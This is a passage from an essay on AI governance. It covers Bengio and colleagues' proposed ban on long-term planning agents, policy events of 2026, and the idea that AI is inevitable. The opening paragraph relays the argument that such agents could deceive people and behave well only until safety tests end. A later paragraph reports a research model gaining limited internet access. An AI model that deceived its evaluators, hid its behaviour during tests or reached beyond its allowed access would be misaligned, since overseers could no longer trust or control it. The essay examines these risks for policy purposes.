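Governments might find it easier to refuse one dangerous kind of AI than to refuse general AI. Bengio and colleagues proposed such a ban in *Science* in 2024, aimed at long-term planning agents. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. Safety tests are unlikely to detect this, because an agent that planned far enough ahead could behave well until the tests were over. The proposal would therefore control the resources needed to build these agents and require developers to report relevant work, rather than rely on testing finished systems.

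A ban like this would cost much less than a ban on general AI. Companies now earn most of their AI revenue from tasks that give quick feedback, and few customers seem to be buying AI to plan ten years ahead. A battery firm could still use AI to write software, negotiate with suppliers and advise its directors. If Barak and Edelman are right that AI systems that plan long-term would have little advantage, a country that obeyed the ban would lose little even if a rival broke it. But the ban wouldn't prevent general AI, because developers could fund it with revenue from other work.

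The ban would be difficult to define. A law can forbid plans longer than a year, but nobody can see from outside how far ahead a system plans, and METR's time horizons don't measure this. A company could evade the limit by building a planner from modules, as Carlsmith describes. It could also build a ten-year planner by running a legal one-month agent 120 times, giving each run the notes from the last.

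*Position* (2025) argues that limits on training compute are a poor guide to risk, and suggests regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Action sequences are easier to observe than planning horizons, because a company could log them. But they measure an agent's independence rather than its foresight, since an agent may need only one action to sign a ten-year lease. A regulator who cares about foresight would have to look at what the actions commit the owner to. No government has adopted the 2024 proposal.

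### What governments and companies did in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company then disconnected its most advanced training from the live internet. It also began requiring each model to pass a review before staff can use it and another before release.

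The pauses show that a leading company can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But OpenAI stopped to fix a problem, and it released GPT-6.2 in mid-November. A better test of restraint would be a company that gave up a profitable model for good, or chose to stay behind a competitor for a year.

The strongest binding measure restricted a rival's access to computing power. Since 19 November, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. This is good evidence that governments can slow AI by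 controlling chips. But the United States is using this power to stay ahead, which may make China less willing to trust it in talks about a joint slowdown.

Most of the other events of 2026 were requests, proposals and promises. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

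Amodei's November plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a developer releases such a model every six months and does no work on the next one during a 90-day wait, its cycle would lengthen to nine months, which would slow it by a third but not stop it. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's earlier call to slow down. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

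Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress hasn't passed it. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

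The United States announced in September that it would hold regular talks with China on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included it.

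On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Countries could comply with all of it and still build general AI. The human oversight requirement would rule out a system that set a country's strategy alone, but not one that advised ministers.

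Of these proposals, only the Sanders and Casar bill tries to stop a kind of AI instead of slowing or supervising its development. The year therefore provides much more evidence that people are alarmed by AI than that they will turn it down. There is also little evidence that turning it down would fail, because no major government has yet tried to enforce a ban.

### Does believing in inevitability make it true?

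Politicians may not try to prevent something they think is bound to happen. Leach studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that industry witnesses often presented its development as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a subcommittee chair, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it’s going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach argues that this belief led Blumenthal to dismiss laws that would slow AI. But Blumenthal may simply have made an accurate forecast, and people can still try to govern a technology they believe is coming. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that developers of advanced AI should need a licence.

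The belief that general AI is inevitable is older than today's AI companies. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces it partly to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1983 that a "singularity", a transformation of human life by technology, was bound to come. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses two essays that present general AI as the next in a series of historical ages. It argues that this framing hides the investments and decisions that produced the technology.

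Believing that the technology is inevitable also makes it easier for companies to justify building it. Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it, and they end by inviting readers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. A new company does little harm by helping if others would build the technology just as soon, but otherwise it is helping to cause what it calls inevitable.

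The belief that general AI is inevitable is most harmful between governments in a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe, because a government that wrongly expects the other to build it can start a race that neither wants.

Something like this happened with the atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb helped persuade the United States to start the Manhattan Project, but Germany had decided by 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme. Allied investigators found evidence in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered.
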